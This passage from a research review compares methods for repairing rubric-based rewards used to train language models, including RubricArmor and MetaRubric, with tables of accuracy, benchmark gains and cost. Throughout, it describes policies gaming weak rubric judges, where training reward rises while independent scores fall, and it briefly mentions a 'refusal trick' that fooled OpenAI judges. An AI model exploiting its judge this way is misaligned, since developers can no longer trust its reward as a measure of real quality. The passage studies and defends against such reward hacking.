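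The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers with known winners. Rubrics that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote in one go picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail*. Most of the gain from repair depended on the attacker writing out complete answers with deliberate faults. When it only described possible faults, accuracy was 71.7%, and when it wrote answers without deliberate faults, accuracy was 72.8%.

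On one group of test sets, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 items, so these gains didn't come from longer lists. The repaired items also state the facts a judge needs to check an answer, which may explain some of the improvement.

Accuracy rose quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off. RubricArmor calls this convergence. Here the term means that one attacker had mostly run out of attacks that the other models would confirm. A policy in training makes far more attempts and can find loopholes that the attacker missed.

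RubricArmor's training test is evidence of early gains, but it was probably too short to show whether this happens. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 user requests, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate reached 33.6%, compared with 30.2% for rubrics written in one go and 28.9% for the untrained model. But three passes through 2,000 requests in batches of 128 make only about 47 updates, while in the medical runs with Rubric Dropout's ordinary baseline, the decline began around step 240. Batch sizes may differ between the studies, so this comparison is rough.

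### Would a stronger judge be enough?

A developer can also keep the rubric and pay for a better judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a strong judge gave much less undeserved credit but couldn't enforce requirements missing from the rubric.

Upgrading the judge may not remove its errors either. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 medical answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a particular rubric item required. GPT-4o-mini still credited the item in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

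As a control, GPT-5.5 deleted generic sentences and kept the required content. The judges still gave 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit. When GPT-5.5 deleted the required content instead, the rate was 11 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 25 points lower for GPT-5.4-mini. The newer judge was more sensitive to what the answer contained, but it still usually missed the deletion. Some of the credit may have been undeserved from the start, in which case GPT-5.5 had little to delete.

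Training gave a similar result. Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on health conversations with each judge in turn, and both times the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

The results for the research agent are more favourable to weak judges. Shao and colleagues replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained the agent from, as both judge and writer of new items. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3 on four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before this training. A judge can evidently be useful without being stronger than the policy, at least for a while, but 1,000 steps may have been too few for the policy to learn what the weak judge misses.

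### Checking that the credited content is there

Fan and Yoon's repair, MetaRubric, asks the judge for three marks on each item and keeps the lowest:

item score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction is whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage is whether it contains the required information or action, and support is whether the answer and the allowed evidence back it up. In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have check-ups and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. An answer that notes regional differences without asking should get zero for coverage, even if the judge is generous about satisfaction.

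All three marks come from the same judge, which may miss the same omission three times. So MetaRubric also has a small reading model answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response. If the policy left out a fact, this model should do worse. Its score adds at most 0.3 to the rubric reward, which is at most 1.

To discourage stock answers, the researchers pair each question with a copy that changes one relevant fact, such as a patient's age from 40 to 60, and adjust the rubric to match. Between stages of training, the system adds up to a fifth to the weight of the kinds of items that the policy fails most often. It also rewrites vague wording, so "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location". Each rewrite must improve agreement with reference judgments on separate answers. But GPT-5.4-mini proposes the rewrites, supplies the reference judgments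 and acts as the training judge, so this test may let through wording that suits the model's own mistakes.

The headline result is a gain of up to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, 500 biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. Other training algorithms without the repair achieved most of that gain:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
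| GRPO | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Best of three other algorithms | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric beats the best alternative by nine, one and six questions in three comparisons. Fan and Yoon ran each configuration only once, so these leads may not hold if the runs are repeated.

To test whether the revisions had produced a better rubric, Fan and Yoon also retrained Qwen3-4B from the beginning on MetaRubric's final rubric. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, the retrained model scored only 9.0 for accuracy, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. Qwen3-4B had scored 13.0 when trained with MetaRubric and 10.6 with ordinary GRPO. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because each one matched the policy's mistakes at that stage. That is plausible, and it would mean that a developer can't skip the revisions by reusing the finished rubric.

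The other parts of the method didn't make up for a fixed rubric. When the item wording and weights were frozen, the same model scored about 9.9, below ordinary GRPO, even though the method kept the evidence checks, the reading model and the paired questions. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the score by 1.2 points. Fan and Yoon didn't repeat the deletion test with the three-part scoring, so it is uncertain how much undeserved credit that scoring removes.

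Code can check some rubric items in place of a judge. For questions about images, Yu and colleagues have a language model extract a value from the answer, such as a time or a position, and code then compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. For items that code can't check, the judge is given a written reference but not the image, because with the image it might fill in what the answer left out.

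### Rubric-free rivals, independent checks and cost

A repaired rubric may beat an ordinary one without beating no rubric at all. Yu and colleagues made one of the cleaner comparisons with training that used no rubric. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets, using either their rubric reward or a check of the final answer. Training with the rubric reward gave scores 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks. But the check was exact, so the result doesn't cover tasks where the alternative to a rubric is a judge's overall opinion.

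Rezaei and colleagues included an overall opinion, the plain score in their table, and it did worse than any reward based on human-written rubrics. However, o3-mini gave the plain scores, while GPT-4.1-mini marked the rubric items. With rubrics written by o3-mini, the policy won 39.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, compared with 42.2% with the plain score, but it did slightly better on the table's other measures.

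For agents, the closest comparison is an early test by Shao and colleagues. They trained the research agent for 500 steps with three fixed rewards, one of which used a single general scoring prompt for every question:

| Reward | Scientific literature | HealthBench | ResearchQA | General research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting agent) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| General scoring prompt | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
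| Rubrics written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Rubrics written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Specific rubrics worked better than the general prompt, especially when their writer had searched the web first. Nearly all the improvement over the starting agent was on one benchmark, and even with the best rubrics, the agent got slightly worse on two others. This may be because these runs used only scientific questions. The final agent, trained for much longer on more varied questions with evolving rubrics, improved on all four benchmarks. Its average score on short factual questions, where long lists don't earn extra credit, also rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

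The repairs differ widely in what they cost and how independently the researchers tested them:

| Repair | Extra model calls | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Online Rubrics Elicitation | At least eight per question at every step | Gemini 2.5 Pro with human-written rubrics, and public benchmarks |
| DR Tulu | One per question at every step to write items | Benchmarks with human-written or human-checked rubrics |
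| Rubric Dropout | None | Claude, with rubrics not used in training |
| RubricArmor | About six per successful round, for up to seven rounds per question, before training | Answer pairs with known winners, and GPT-4.1 |
| MetaRubric | Reading questions for each answer, plus grading and revision between stages | PubMedQA's correct answers, and GPT-5.5 |

RubricArmor and MetaRubric used judges from the same company for training and much of the final testing. Liu and colleagues' refusal trick worked on two OpenAI judges, so agreement between related models is weak protection against such tricks. Claude is a more independent check on a policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, but it also graded with rubrics, so it could fail to catch answers that meet the rubric items but are worse overall. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare whole answers without a rubric, so they are a useful complement. A stronger test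 of any repair would run such comparisons throughout a long training run, alongside an ordinary rubric and a rubric-free score from the same judge.

Such a test would cost more than some of the repairs, such as Rubric Dropout, which needs no extra judging. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so Yang and colleagues could afford to check the policy with it only every 20 steps.
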